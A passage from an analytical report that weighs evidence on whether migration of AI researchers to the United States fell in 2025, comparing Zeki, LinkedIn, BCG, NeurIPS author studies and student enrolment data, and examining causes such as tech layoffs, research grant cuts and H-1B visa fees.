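| Recorded arrivals and departures in 2025 | Both drop steeply in most countries | US arrivals drop and departures hold up or rise |
| Recorded job changes within the United States | Drop steeply too | Change much less |

A fair comparison would use a 2025 value recalculated from data compiled in late 2026, because the 2024 value of about 130 comes from data that Zeki compiled roughly a year after most of the moves. Zeki would also have to keep the same list of countries and the same definition of an AI author or inventor. If the new value is near 130, there was no real fall. If it is about 78, the fall was 40%, and if it is still about 26, the 80% fall reported by the AI Index was right. The next AI Index, due in spring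 2027 if Stanford HAI keeps to its schedule, would be a natural place to publish the result.

Separate figures for arrivals and departures would help sooner, since Zeki already tracks both. But they couldn't distinguish late data from a worldwide freeze in migration, because either would reduce recorded moves in both directions. Figures for job changes within a country could distinguish the two, because late data would reduce them and a freeze in migration wouldn't. A researcher who moves from Google in California to a startup in New York is just as likely as one who moves abroad to leave an old profile online.

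## Do other measures show fewer AI researchers coming?

Most other measures also point to fewer arrivals in 2025, but they suggest a fall closer to 15% than 80%. None of them covers the same people as Zeki. LinkedIn and BCG include many people who have never published anything, studies of conference authors cover a much smaller elite, and universities count students in every subject.

### LinkedIn's net AI talent migration

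The closest comparison is in chapter 4 of the AI Index 2026. LinkedIn's figures, like Zeki's, are net flows and run to 2025.

Stanford HAI explains the method in the appendix. When a member changes the location on their profile from Paris to London, LinkedIn counts a migration. It tracks these changes for everyone it classes as AI talent, then works out, for each country:

net AI talent migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ all LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

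The text of the chapter gives the United States a net gain of 1.2 people per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. LinkedIn has well over 100 million members in the United States, so that is a net gain of well over 12,000 people. Zeki's figure of 312 is much smaller, partly because LinkedIn counts a much broader group.

The formula divides by all LinkedIn members, not just AI talent, so the value can rise without any change in migration. If twice as many of the engineers who move each year add AI skills to their profiles, the value doubles. AI skills have spread quickly on LinkedIn, so a steady value for the United States would mean its gain from migration had shrunk relative to its AI workforce.

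LinkedIn's data may be less affected by reporting lag than Zeki's. The appendix doesn't say how LinkedIn dates moves, but if it uses the date the profile changed, someone who moves in 2025 and updates their profile in 2026 counts as a 2026 arrival. Each year then loses some late reports but gains others from the year before, so the latest year doesn't look artificially low. LinkedIn misses people who open an account after they arrive, probably including many students, because their profiles never show a move.

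Stanford HAI charts the balance from 2021 to 2025 but prints only the last value of each line, which is 0.92 for the United States. The earlier values must also fit on the chart's axis, which runs from −1 to 1. An 89% fall to 0.92 would have started at about 8.4, and an 80% fall at 4.6. Both are far off the chart, so LinkedIn's measure has not fallen as steeply as Zeki's.

However, the line may span a change in definition. Since 2023, LinkedIn has separated AI engineering skills from "AI literacy" skills such as using ChatGPT, according to *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the website of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. LinkedIn now counts only the engineering skills when it measures migration.

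### Two different values for 2025

The line chart gives the United States 0.92, but a bar chart one page earlier gives it 1.22 for the same year. The two charts use the same unit and source, and their titles differ only in the years, but their values differ for almost every country. The table adds the 2024 values from the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

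| Net AI talent migration per 10,000 members | 2024, previous edition | 2025, bar chart | 2025, line chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.92 | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.13 | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Cyprus | 4.67 | 0.62 | 2.93 |
| Ireland | 2.17 | not in the top 15 | 2.48 |
| Germany | 2.13 | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| United States | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| United Kingdom | not in the top 15 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
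| Canada | not in the top 15 | 1.23 | 0.07 |

Compared with the US figure of 1.07 in 2024, the bar chart shows a rise of 14% and the line chart shows a fall of 14%.

Stanford HAI doesn't explain why the two charts differ. A difference of scale can't explain it, because the line chart's values are 48% higher than the bar chart's for Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates but 25% lower for the United States. Covering only part of the year doesn't explain it either, because that should make the bar chart's values smaller almost everywhere, and they are larger for the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

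A better clue is that the line chart includes Bulgaria and Slovakia as well as all 48 countries and territories that the appendix names in LinkedIn's sample. This suggests that the team drew the chart from a different LinkedIn file.

The two files may also define AI talent differently. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI described AI talent as members who had added AI skills or worked in AI, and did not require at least two engineering skills. If the line chart still used that definition, it should match the previous edition more closely than the bar chart does. It does for Luxembourg, Cyprus, Ireland and Germany, but not for the United Arab Emirates, so a mix-up of definitions is only a reasonable guess.

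The appendix also uses an old figure in its sample interpretation. It gives the United States a net flow of 1.07, which is the 2024 value and matches neither 2025 chart.

News coverage seems to have relied on the bar chart. StrongYes, a small news site, gave 4.4 for the Emirates, 1.22 for the United States and 1.04 for the United Kingdom, and didn't mention the other set of figures. Until Stanford HAI or LinkedIn says which chart is right, it is safest to assume that the American balance was positive and changed modestly in 2025, though we don't know in which direction.

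### Arrivals in BCG's data

Like Zeki's balance, LinkedIn's can't show whether arrivals or departures changed. BCG (2026) comes closer to counting arrivals. It uses public data from professional social networks to follow 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree, and looks at where those who moved abroad in 2025 went. It counts as AI talent anyone with at least one skill from a list that ranges from PyTorch, a common tool for building neural networks, to data science in general.

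Worldwide, international moves by this group fell by 12% in 2025. BCG also reports that AI was the only one of its four categories in which the American share of moves fell. The share rose by 4.0 percentage points among highly skilled people overall, by 2.6 points in science and engineering, and by 1.2 points among people with PhDs.

BCG doesn't publish the number of AI workers who arrived in the United States, but that number must have fallen by more than 12%, because the total shrank by 12% and the American share of it also fell. If the share slipped from 20% to 19%, for example, arrivals would have fallen by about 16%.

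By the same arithmetic, an 80% fall in arrivals would have cut a 20% share to about 4.5%. BCG's figures are far from that, and its conclusion that the United States is "no longer extending its lead in AI talent" also suggests a much smaller change.

Worldwide moves by people with PhDs in any field fell by 19%, but the American share of those moves grew, so arrivals in the United States fell by less than 19%. If that share started at 20%, arrivals would have fallen by about 14%. People with PhDs are probably more similar to Zeki's AI authors and inventors than BCG's AI talent is, though most PhD holders work on something other than AI.

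BCG also found that India had become one of the top three destinations for AI talent, and that the United States was among the largest sources of arrivals. BCG takes this as a sign that Indians are returning home. Some of the drop in India's net outflow in the Zeki data may therefore be real, and some of the fall in the American balance may come from researchers leaving.

If BCG's 2025 figures lag as Zeki's may, the real falls were smaller still.

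### Authors at the leading AI conference

Other researchers use papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI conference, instead of career databases. They look up where each author earned a first degree, as a rough stand-in for country of origin, and where the author works now.

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, first studied a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and repeated the study for 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still the top destination for these researchers. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied the same method to NeurIPS 2025, using a random sample of 600 papers and almost 4,000 authors.

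| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors who work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | 51% |
| Of those, the share who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those, the share who work at American institutions | 56% | about a third | about 22% |

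The 56% in the last row comes from the original study, and the other figures are calculated. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Since 42% of all authors worked at American organizations, these graduates made up 16% of all authors, or about a third of those with Chinese first degrees. The Economist's figures for 2025 give 11% of all authors, or about 22% of those with Chinese first degrees.

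The fall from 56% to 22% is in a share, not in a count of people moving to the United States. Chinese universities and companies now produce far more NeurIPS papers than they did in 2019, and most of the additional authors have never left China. These authors lower the share in the United States even if as many people move there as before.

The number of China-educated authors at American institutions has probably risen, even though their share of all authors fell from about 16% in 2019 to 11% in 2025. Their number would have risen if the total number of authors grew by more than about 45%, and NeurIPS has grown far more than that.

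The Economist gives two more reasons for caution. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, and many of the best researchers in America work at companies that publish little. Someone who leaves a university for OpenAI may stop presenting papers at the conference while still living in America.

The trackers also respond slowly, because they count an author who came to the United States in 1995 as much as one who came last year. Even a complete stop in arrivals would take years to show fully. The trackers' data are consistent with a gradual loss of America's share since 2019, much of it before 2022, when Zeki's balance for the United States was still at its peak. They can't show whether there was a sudden fall in 2025.

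Researchers from outside America and China deserve more attention in this debate. Zeki seems to leave out moves to and from China, so they are the more relevant group for the 89% figure. According to MacroPolo, people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 58% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 75% in 2022. The share of everyone else, including Indians and Europeans, therefore fell from 42% to 25%. That share fell most steeply before 2022, and The Economist's figures imply a partial recovery to about 30% in 2025.

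### What happened to 100 Chinese researchers

Exactly 100 of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's first sample had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports where they worked six years later. Matt Sheehan, who had helped write the original study, and Sophie Zhuang wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization in Washington.

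Eighty-seven researchers were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held temporary research posts. The ten who returned to China included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

This measures departures, not arrivals, because everyone in the group was in the United States at the start. But it helps estimate how many people leave each year, which the AI Index leaves out. Losing 13 people out of 100 over six years is about 2.3% a year. If all AI authors and inventors in the United States left at that rate, about 5,000 would leave each year, which matches the highest number of departures assumed in the earlier table.

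The rate is only a rough guide. With 100 people, the true share who stayed could easily be anywhere from 79% to 92%. American-born researchers probably leave less often than immigrants. Ten of the 13 who left went to China, and the Zeki figures don't seem to include moves to China.

Sheehan and Zhuang are less optimistic about arrivals. They see signs that more of China's best AI researchers never come to the United States, but they call the evidence limited. They rely mainly on the 2022 conference data, which don't separate a change in researchers' choices from the growth of research in China.

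### New international students

Zeki may not count researchers who first come to the United States as students. University enrollment figures can therefore show a change that Zeki misses, but the available figures cover all fields, not just AI.

The Institute of International Education (IIE), a nonprofit, surveys universities each autumn. WTOP's *U.S. International Student Enrollment Is Down* (2025) reported that the number of new international students fell by 17% in autumn 2025. The number of international graduate students, new and continuing, fell by 12%, while the number of undergraduates rose by 2%. IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* (2025) states that the 828 universities and colleges that replied have 63% of the country's international students. IIE's head of research called the survey historically reliable but only a snapshot.

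Most of this drop does not show in the overall total, which BUILA's *New international enrolments in US down 17% this fall* put at 1% below the previous year. The total fell so little because it includes people on Optional Practical Training, a program that lets foreign graduates work in the United States for a limited time. Their number grew by 14%, which reflects arrivals from years earlier.

The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from colleges, found a smaller fall. International graduate enrollment was down by nearly 6%, or about 10,000 students, according to *Fall Enrollment Increased 1%, International Students Declined*. The two organizations cover different sets of institutions, which may account for some of the gap.

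The decline began before 2025. Shorelight's *Understanding the New Open Doors Data* reports that new international enrollment fell by 7% in the 2024/25 academic year, and new international graduate enrollment by 15%. Shorelight recruits international students for American universities, but the figures come from Open Doors, IIE's fuller annual census. The 7% drop and the 17% drop that followed imply that new international enrollment at all levels fell by about 23% in two years.

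A smaller intake in one year also reduces the total number of students the next year. If every graduate student stays for two years, and 100 arrive in 2023 and 85 in 2024, the total in 2024 is 185. If another 85 arrive in 2025, the total still falls to 170, a drop of 8%. A large part of IIE's 12% fall in graduate students could therefore come from the weak 2024 intake. Andrews and Shaffer, in *New Data Show Significant Declines in International Student Enrollment*, warn that the autumn 2025 figures don't yet fully reflect the effects of recent immigration policy.

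Computing may have done better or worse than the average. It depends heavily on foreign students. In the AI Index 2026, 67% of 2024 master's graduates in AI software fields were not US residents. In American education statistics, this normally means students on temporary visas, who do live in the country while they study.

The term "AI software" may follow the *AI Talent Report* (2025) from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which uses "software side" for the people who prepare data and design, train and deploy models. The 67% is weak evidence about recent arrivals, because most master's students who graduated in 2024 started in about 2022, the year of Zeki's peak. Any drop in arrivals since then should begin to appear among the graduates of 2026 and 2027.

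For the same reason, the students missing from campus in autumn 2025 can't explain Zeki's low value for that year. Few of them would have published AI research or taken a job by December.

Visa totals are even harder to interpret. Student visas cover every subject. The H-1B is the main temporary work visa for skilled foreign employees, and the law caps most new ones, so companies tend to use up roughly the same number each year, however many AI researchers want one. Many H-1B visas also go to people who already live in the United States, often former students, so a new visa doesn't necessarily mean that someone has moved to the country.

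### Foreign graduates who stay

The United States can also lose researchers when foreign students go home after graduating, though for years very few did. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years. The data end in 2018, so these graduates decided whether to stay under very different conditions.

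The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Carnegie study, in which 87% stayed, because the two groups differ. The Carnegie researchers already had places at American institutions in 2019, and many have since become professors or joined large companies. The Economist's sample includes people who finished their degrees more recently, and others who studied in countries such as Britain or Singapore.

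Secrecy at American companies could also inflate the 28%, because researchers who stay abroad and stop publishing drop out of the sample, while those who return to Chinese universities remain in it. But secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If 88 researchers were abroad and 12 were in China, about 57 of the 88 would have to stop publishing at NeurIPS for the 12 to make up 28% of those still in the sample.

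DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is a less useful test. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers named on the company's main papers and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. But a list of people who worked for a Chinese company is bound to include many returnees, and it leaves out Chinese graduates of American universities who stayed at companies such as Google.

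### How the measures compare

| Source | People covered | Latest data | What it measures | Direction for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, bar chart | Members with AI skills or jobs | 2025 | Net flow | Up 14% in a year |
| LinkedIn, line chart | Members with AI skills or jobs | 2025 | Net flow | Down 14% in a year |
| BCG | Graduates with at least one AI skill | 2025 | Arrivals | Down by more than 12% in a year |
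| The Economist | NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees | 2025 | Share who work in the United States | Down from 56% to about 22% since 2019 |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese NeurIPS authors in the United States | 2025 | Share who stayed | 87% after six years |
| IIE | New international students, all fields | Autumn 2025 | Arrivals | Down 17% in a year |
| National Student Clearinghouse | International graduate students, all fields | Autumn 2025 | Stock | Down nearly 6% in a year |
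| CSET | Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates | 2018 | Share who stayed five years | About 90% |

Only BCG and IIE measure arrivals in 2025. BCG reports a fall of more than 12% among AI workers, and IIE reports a fall of 17% among new students in all fields.

A fall only slightly larger than this could produce Zeki's result. The earlier table showed that a 19% drop in arrivals is enough if about 5,000 AI researchers leave each year, which is roughly the rate at which the Carnegie group left.

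If only 2,500 people left each year for the countries that Zeki appears to include, arrivals would have had to fall by 31%, about twice as much as the other sources suggest. Late data would then be the most likely explanation for the difference.

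## What could have reduced moves to the United States?

The AI Index reports the decline but does not test its causes. About two thirds of the fall from the 2022 peak had happened by the end of 2024, before the Trump administration introduced its visa, entry and funding measures. A slump in technology hiring is therefore a more plausible cause of that part of the fall.

The table lists the main possible causes alongside Zeki's series, in which the annual US gain fell from 3,895 people in 2022 to about 1,560 in 2024 and 312 in 2025.

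| Candidate cause | Start | Fall from 2022 to 2024 | Fall from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and slower hiring at technology companies | Late 2022 | Probably a large part | Some |
| American AI laboratories' offices abroad | Mostly 2023 onward | A little | A little |
| Cuts to research grants | Early 2025 | None | Possibly some |
| Student visa measures | Spring 2025 | None | Very little |
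| Entry bans | June 2025 | None | Very little |
| $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions | 21 September 2025 | None | Little, in the last three months |
| Weighted H-1B lottery | March 2026 | None | None |

### Technology hiring after 2022

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022. In January 2023, Google announced 12,000 and Microsoft 10,000, and Amazon raised its planned cuts to 18,000. Net migration of AI researchers to the United States started to fall at about the same time.

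Most foreign researchers need an employer to sponsor their visa, so a hiring slump reduces arrivals. Layoffs also increase departures, because a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another employer, switch to a different visa or leave.

Arrivals didn't have to fall dramatically to produce Zeki's numbers. If 5,000 AI researchers left the United States every year, arrivals fell from about 8,900 in 2022 to 6,560 in 2024, a 26% drop. If departures instead rose from 5,000 to 6,000 over that period, arrivals fell by only 15%.

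Tax law may have added to the decline. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including the pay of many software developers, over five years instead of taking it at once. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

AI companies were booming in these years, but they don't seem to have hired more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% over that period, and that the additional graduates took jobs in academia, not industry. Some companies offered leading researchers millions of dollars, but few of the more than 220,000 people Zeki counts in the United States ever get such an offer.

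Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024, while employment among older developers kept growing. People who move abroad for a job are often young, so a weak job market for beginners could reduce migration. However, the figure covers developers of all kinds, most of whom don't work in AI research.

Government figures support the hiring explanation. In *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), the White House proclamation that introduced the $100,000 payment, President Trump noted that unemployment in computer occupations had risen from an average of 1.98% in 2019 to 3.02% in 2025. He cited the rise as a reason to restrict visas, but it also suggests that demand for computer workers had weakened before the restriction.

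Hiring explains the 2025 decline less well. Using Zeki's hiring records, Quinn reported that recruitment of software engineers at the leading American AI companies recovered slightly that year. That would suggest net migration should have levelled off, but it fell by another 80%.

### American laboratories abroad

An American company can also hire researchers where they already live. OpenAI announced its first foreign office, in London, in June 2023, and later added offices in Dublin, Tokyo, Singapore, Zurich and other cities. Anthropic has opened offices in several of the same cities. Google and Meta had large research groups in Europe long before the peak in Zeki's data.

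OpenAI's Zurich office is an example of how this lowers the American figure. In December 2024, OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to start it. Zeki would have counted three arrivals in the United States if they had moved to San Francisco, but they stayed in Zurich, so it had no move to count in either country.

The new offices are probably too small to explain much of the decline. America's annual gain has fallen by nearly 3,600 people since 2022, and many of the staff in these offices work in sales or support. The big technology companies' engineering centers in India employ far more people and may matter more, but it's hard to tell how many of their engineers would otherwise have moved to the United States.

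Visa limits can also lead companies to open offices abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that after Congress let the annual limit on H-1B visas drop in 2004, American multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for every visa they failed to get, mainly in Canada, India and China. In a September 2025 letter, the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, warned that the $100,000 payment could drive outsourcing, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

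Some of these moves may only be delayed. After a year in a foreign office, an employee can often transfer to the United States on an L-1 visa, which isn't subject to the $100,000 payment.

### Federal research funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, canceled more than 1,500 grants in the spring of 2025. The agency said the projects no longer fit its priorities and singled out work on diversity and misinformation. The administration then proposed cutting the NSF's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, though it wanted to protect AI research. Congress rejected the cut and gave the agency about $8.75 billion in January 2026.

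AI research therefore lost less than many other fields, but the uncertainty may still have affected it. A professor who doesn't know whether a grant will continue is less likely to offer a three-year position to someone abroad. Several universities reduced or paused doctoral admissions that spring. The additional AI PhDs who went into academia between 2022 and 2024 were also more exposed to the cuts than they would have been at a company.

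The cuts could have raised departures too. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its readers whether they were considering leaving the United States because of the disruption to science. Of the roughly 1,600 scientists who answered, 75% said yes. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll probably overstates the share, and many of those considering a move may not make one.

Even so, a small effect would be enough to explain most of the fall in the balance between 2024 and 2025. An extra 1,000 departures would be less than half a percent of the AI authors and inventors in the United States, but would account for about 80% of the fall.

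### Student visas and entry bans

In the spring of 2025 immigration officials terminated thousands of foreign students' records in a federal database, which put the students' legal status in doubt. They restored most of the records in late April after students sued. On 27 May the State Department told embassies to stop scheduling student visa interviews, while students admitted for the autumn were applying for visas. Interviews resumed in June, with a new rule that applicants make their social media accounts public.

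Policy toward Chinese students was erratic. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on 28 May that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some of them, including those studying in critical fields. In August, President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

New international enrollment fell by 17% that autumn, too late to affect Zeki's figure for 2025. The measures could still have lowered that year's figure by prompting people who had already graduated to leave. Any larger effect should come toward the end of the decade, when the students who did not enroll would have started work.

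The entry bans affect fewer people but are much stricter. On 4 June 2025 President Trump barred most nationals of twelve countries, including Iran, and restricted visas, including student visas, for nationals of seven more. He cited security risks, poor vetting and the number of visitors who overstay. In December he roughly doubled the list, effective 1 January 2026.

None of the restricted countries is among the 21 in Zeki's data, so the 89% figure probably excludes people who can no longer move directly from one of them. But the bans apply by nationality, so they can also stop an Iranian citizen who works in Toronto from taking a job in California, a move Zeki would normally count. Iran has long sent many engineers to North American universities, so the bans could affect AI research more than they affect the figure.

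### The $100,000 payment for H-1B petitions

To hire someone on an H-1B visa, an employer files a petition. The law caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and a lottery decides who gets them when demand is higher. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from this cap and can file all year. Employers typically paid fees of $2,000 to $5,000, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.

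On 19 September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions, starting two days later. The announcement caused a brief panic. *Trump's new $100K fee on H-1B visas will hurt the tech companies* (NPR, 2025) reports that Amazon told employees abroad to clear US customs before the deadline, and that Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase sent similar messages. Officials then explained that existing visas and renewals were exempt.

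The payment applies mainly to people outside the United States who don't already have an H-1B visa. Foreign students who graduate from American universities and switch to an H-1B without leaving the country are normally exempt. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the government can also exempt workers when that is in the national interest, but immigration officials said such exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare" and would require that no American was available for the job.

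This makes the payment unusually relevant to Zeki's figure. Zeki may miss researchers who first come as students, but it can count someone who leaves a job in Bangalore for one in Seattle, and that kind of hire now costs an extra $100,000. The payment would affect India most. Jacob (2026), in *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*, reported that 71% of the H-1B petitions approved in fiscal 2024 were for people born in India and 11.7% for people born in China.

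How much the payment deters an employer depends on the salary. Over a three-year visa, it comes to about $33,000 a year. A company that pays an AI researcher $500,000 a year might accept that, especially if it would otherwise lose them to a competitor, but a university that pays a postdoctoral researcher $70,000 probably wouldn't.

The payment nevertheless came too late to explain much of the fall in 2025. If the United States had kept gaining 130 researchers a month until 21 September, it would have gained about 1,125 by then. To end the year with a gain of 312, it would have had to lose a net 240 or so a month for the rest of the year. Companies had filed most of their petitions for jobs starting in October well before the deadline, so the payment didn't apply to the year's main group of new H-1B workers. If Zeki compiled its data before the autumn, the payment couldn't have affected the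 figure.

Few employers have paid. Jacob reported that the administration counted just over 700 petitions with the payment in its first year. The count doesn't measure how many researchers stayed away, because an employer that decides against a hire doesn't file a petition. Some employers probably hired foreign graduates already in the country instead. That would reduce arrivals, but it could also reduce departures by giving those graduates a reason to stay.

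### Court rulings and the position in late 2026

The Chamber of Commerce sued over the payment in October 2025. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, joined the case, according to the law firm Fragomen. They lost in December, when Judge Beryl Howell rejected the argument that the president lacked the power to impose the payment (Fortune, 2025). She relied on a law that lets him restrict the entry of foreigners when he finds their entry harmful to American interests.

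Twenty states brought a separate case in Massachusetts, where Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the policy on 8 June 2026. He ruled that the payment was a tax that Congress had never authorized and that officials had skipped the required rulemaking. On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling. The National Law Review concluded that the government could not enforce the payment while its appeal continued. The Chamber's appeal and a third case, in California, were also pending.

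President Trump extended the payment in September 2026, until 21 September 2027, although it remained blocked. It could return if the government wins its appeal, and that risk alone may deter employers from hiring people from abroad.

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) also proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the annual cap. The fee's stated purpose is to help pay for the immigration system, and the proposal relies on a law on immigration fees rather than the president's power over entry.

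The proposal would affect different people from the 2025 payment:

| Hire | 2025 payment | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires an engineer who lives in India | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| A company hires a foreign graduate of an American university who is already in the country | Normally exempt | $103,265 |
| A university hires a researcher from abroad | $100,000 | Exempt |
| A university hires a foreign graduate who is already in the country | Normally exempt | Exempt |

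If both were in force, a company that hired from abroad would owe $203,265. The second row probably matters most for AI, because many foreign researchers at American companies first came to study, and the 2025 payment left that route open.

According to the Free Press Journal's *US Proposes Over ₹98 Lakhs Additional Fee On Cap-Subject H-1B Visa Applications*, the department expects the fee to raise $8.8 billion a year. Raising that much would take about 85,000 petitions, the entire annual cap, so the department is assuming that employers would still fill every place.

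Some states have added their own limits. In January 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered public universities not to sponsor H-1B workers without written permission from a state commission. The order covers several large universities with AI departments and does not depend on the federal payment.

### The weighted lottery

The same proclamation directed officials to give priority to highly skilled and highly paid workers. The Department of Homeland Security responded with a weighted lottery, first used in March 2026 for jobs starting that October. It sorts job offers into four wage levels, based on typical pay for the occupation and area. An offer gets four entries at the top level and one at the bottom. The department estimated that this would roughly double the chances of people at the top level and halve them at the bottom.

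The change probably helps well-paid AI researchers. A new PhD with an offer far above the usual local salary can qualify for the top level despite little experience. A founder who can't afford high salaries, or a beginner at a small company, has worse odds than before.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research organization that analyzes federal records, expected the payment and the weighted lottery to reduce participation in the program and to change which jobs and locations it served. The effect on companies that supply contract IT staff already seems large. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a 92% fall in registrations by large outsourcing firms. Most of their employees wouldn't count as AI authors or inventors, so this fall is weak direct evidence about AI research. It could help AI laboratories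 by leaving more visas for their workers.

### The government's case

The White House argues that employers have used H-1B visas to replace American workers with cheaper foreign ones. Its proclamation makes several claims:

- IT workers' share of the program rose from 32% in fiscal 2003 to an average of more than 65% in the last five fiscal years, and outsourcing companies are among the largest users.
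- One study found that employers paid 36% less for "entry-level" H-1B positions than for regular full-time workers.
- Among recent graduates, unemployment was 6.1% in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering.
- One software company received approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers in fiscal 2025 while announcing over 15,000 layoffs.

The proclamation also makes a security argument: low wages discourage Americans from careers in technology, which puts the country's lead at risk.

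The government has a serious argument about talent. When demand exceeds the cap, an unweighted lottery gives a junior programmer at an outsourcing firm the same chance as a leading AI researcher. A high price or a weighted draw should shift places toward the people employers value most. The White House therefore presents the payment as a way to keep hiring "the best of the best" and says the old system made them harder to attract.

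Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 3.02% unemployment rate in computer occupations was below the national rate, which was above 4% in 2025. H-1B approvals include renewals for people who already work at a company, so 5,000 approvals don't mean 5,000 new arrivals. Layoffs and approvals at the same company can also involve different jobs.

The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) describes a separate administration order from September 2026 that calls for closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using the H-1B program.

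### Replies from economists, universities and employers

Economists disagree more about the program's overall effect than about whether some American workers lose. To show the harm, the White House cites a 2017 study in which the economists John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found that, without foreign computer scientists, American ones would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and their employment would have been 6.1% to 10.8% higher. But they also concluded that the foreign workers increased output, lowered consumer prices and left Americans better off overall. Their study supports the claim that American computer scientists were worse off, but not the claim that the program harms the economy.

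It's also about ordinary computer scientists during the dot-com boom. The case for protecting workers is weaker for AI researchers with rare skills, whose work can create jobs for others. But many of the people Zeki counts do work closer to ordinary software engineering.

The 2025 payment applied in full to universities whenever they hired from abroad, even though they are exempt from the cap and so never competed with outsourcing firms in the lottery. For the same reason, a weighted lottery can't compensate them. Charging universities does nothing to stop outsourcing firms from crowding out talented researchers, if that is the aim.

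Employers say they use the program when they can't find qualified Americans. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the payment would hurt small and medium-sized firms most and would limit opportunities for foreign students educated in the United States. The argument about students was debatable in 2025, since most of them were exempt and may have become more attractive to hire. It is much stronger against the fee proposed in August 2026, which would apply to these students when they join a company.

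## What does the UAE's 121% rise in AI talent concentration measure?

The figure measures growth in the percentage of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates who count as AI talent. That percentage more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, but only to about 0.7%. Migration probably contributed a good deal, but the figure doesn't measure how much. India's percentage grew almost as fast, even though more AI workers leave India than move there.

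### From one line in April to a headline in May

The UAE's state news agency, WAM, covered the AI Index on 16 April 2026, three days after its release. WAM's story, which ran in Khaleej Times as *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* (2026), reported in one line that AI talent concentration had increased by "more than 100 percent" since 2019. Khan, in *UAE among top nations for AI adoption and talent amid investment boost*, wrote about schools, investment and AI use instead. The exact figure of 121% appeared in a regional newsletter, Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*.

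The figure reached a wider audience in May, when Sheikh Saif bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy prime minister and interior minister, posted it on X. According to Gulf News' *UAE records world's highest increase in AI talent concentration over six years*, he credited a leadership that had put human development and attracting talent first, and added, "The UAE does not wait for the future, it creates it." *The UAE is leading the way in the global AI race* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported that in February he had cited a different ranking, telling a summit in Dubai that the country led the world in an index of AI adoption.

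The numbers in the May post match the chart in the AI Index. The UAE came first with 121%, followed by India (120%), Saudi Arabia (113%), Cyprus (112%) and Portugal (111%). "First globally" is too strong because LinkedIn's sample covers 48 countries and territories and excludes China, Japan, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan. The UAE also leads India by only one percentage point.

The chart doesn't show whether anyone moved to the countries on the list, although Gulf News called them the "fastest-growing destinations" for AI talent concentration.

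### Who counts as AI talent

Members report their own skills and jobs, which determine whether they count as AI talent. Someone who worked as a data scientist in 2018 and now runs a restaurant still counts, and people seldom delete skills from their profiles, so the number tends to rise over time even if nobody new takes up AI.

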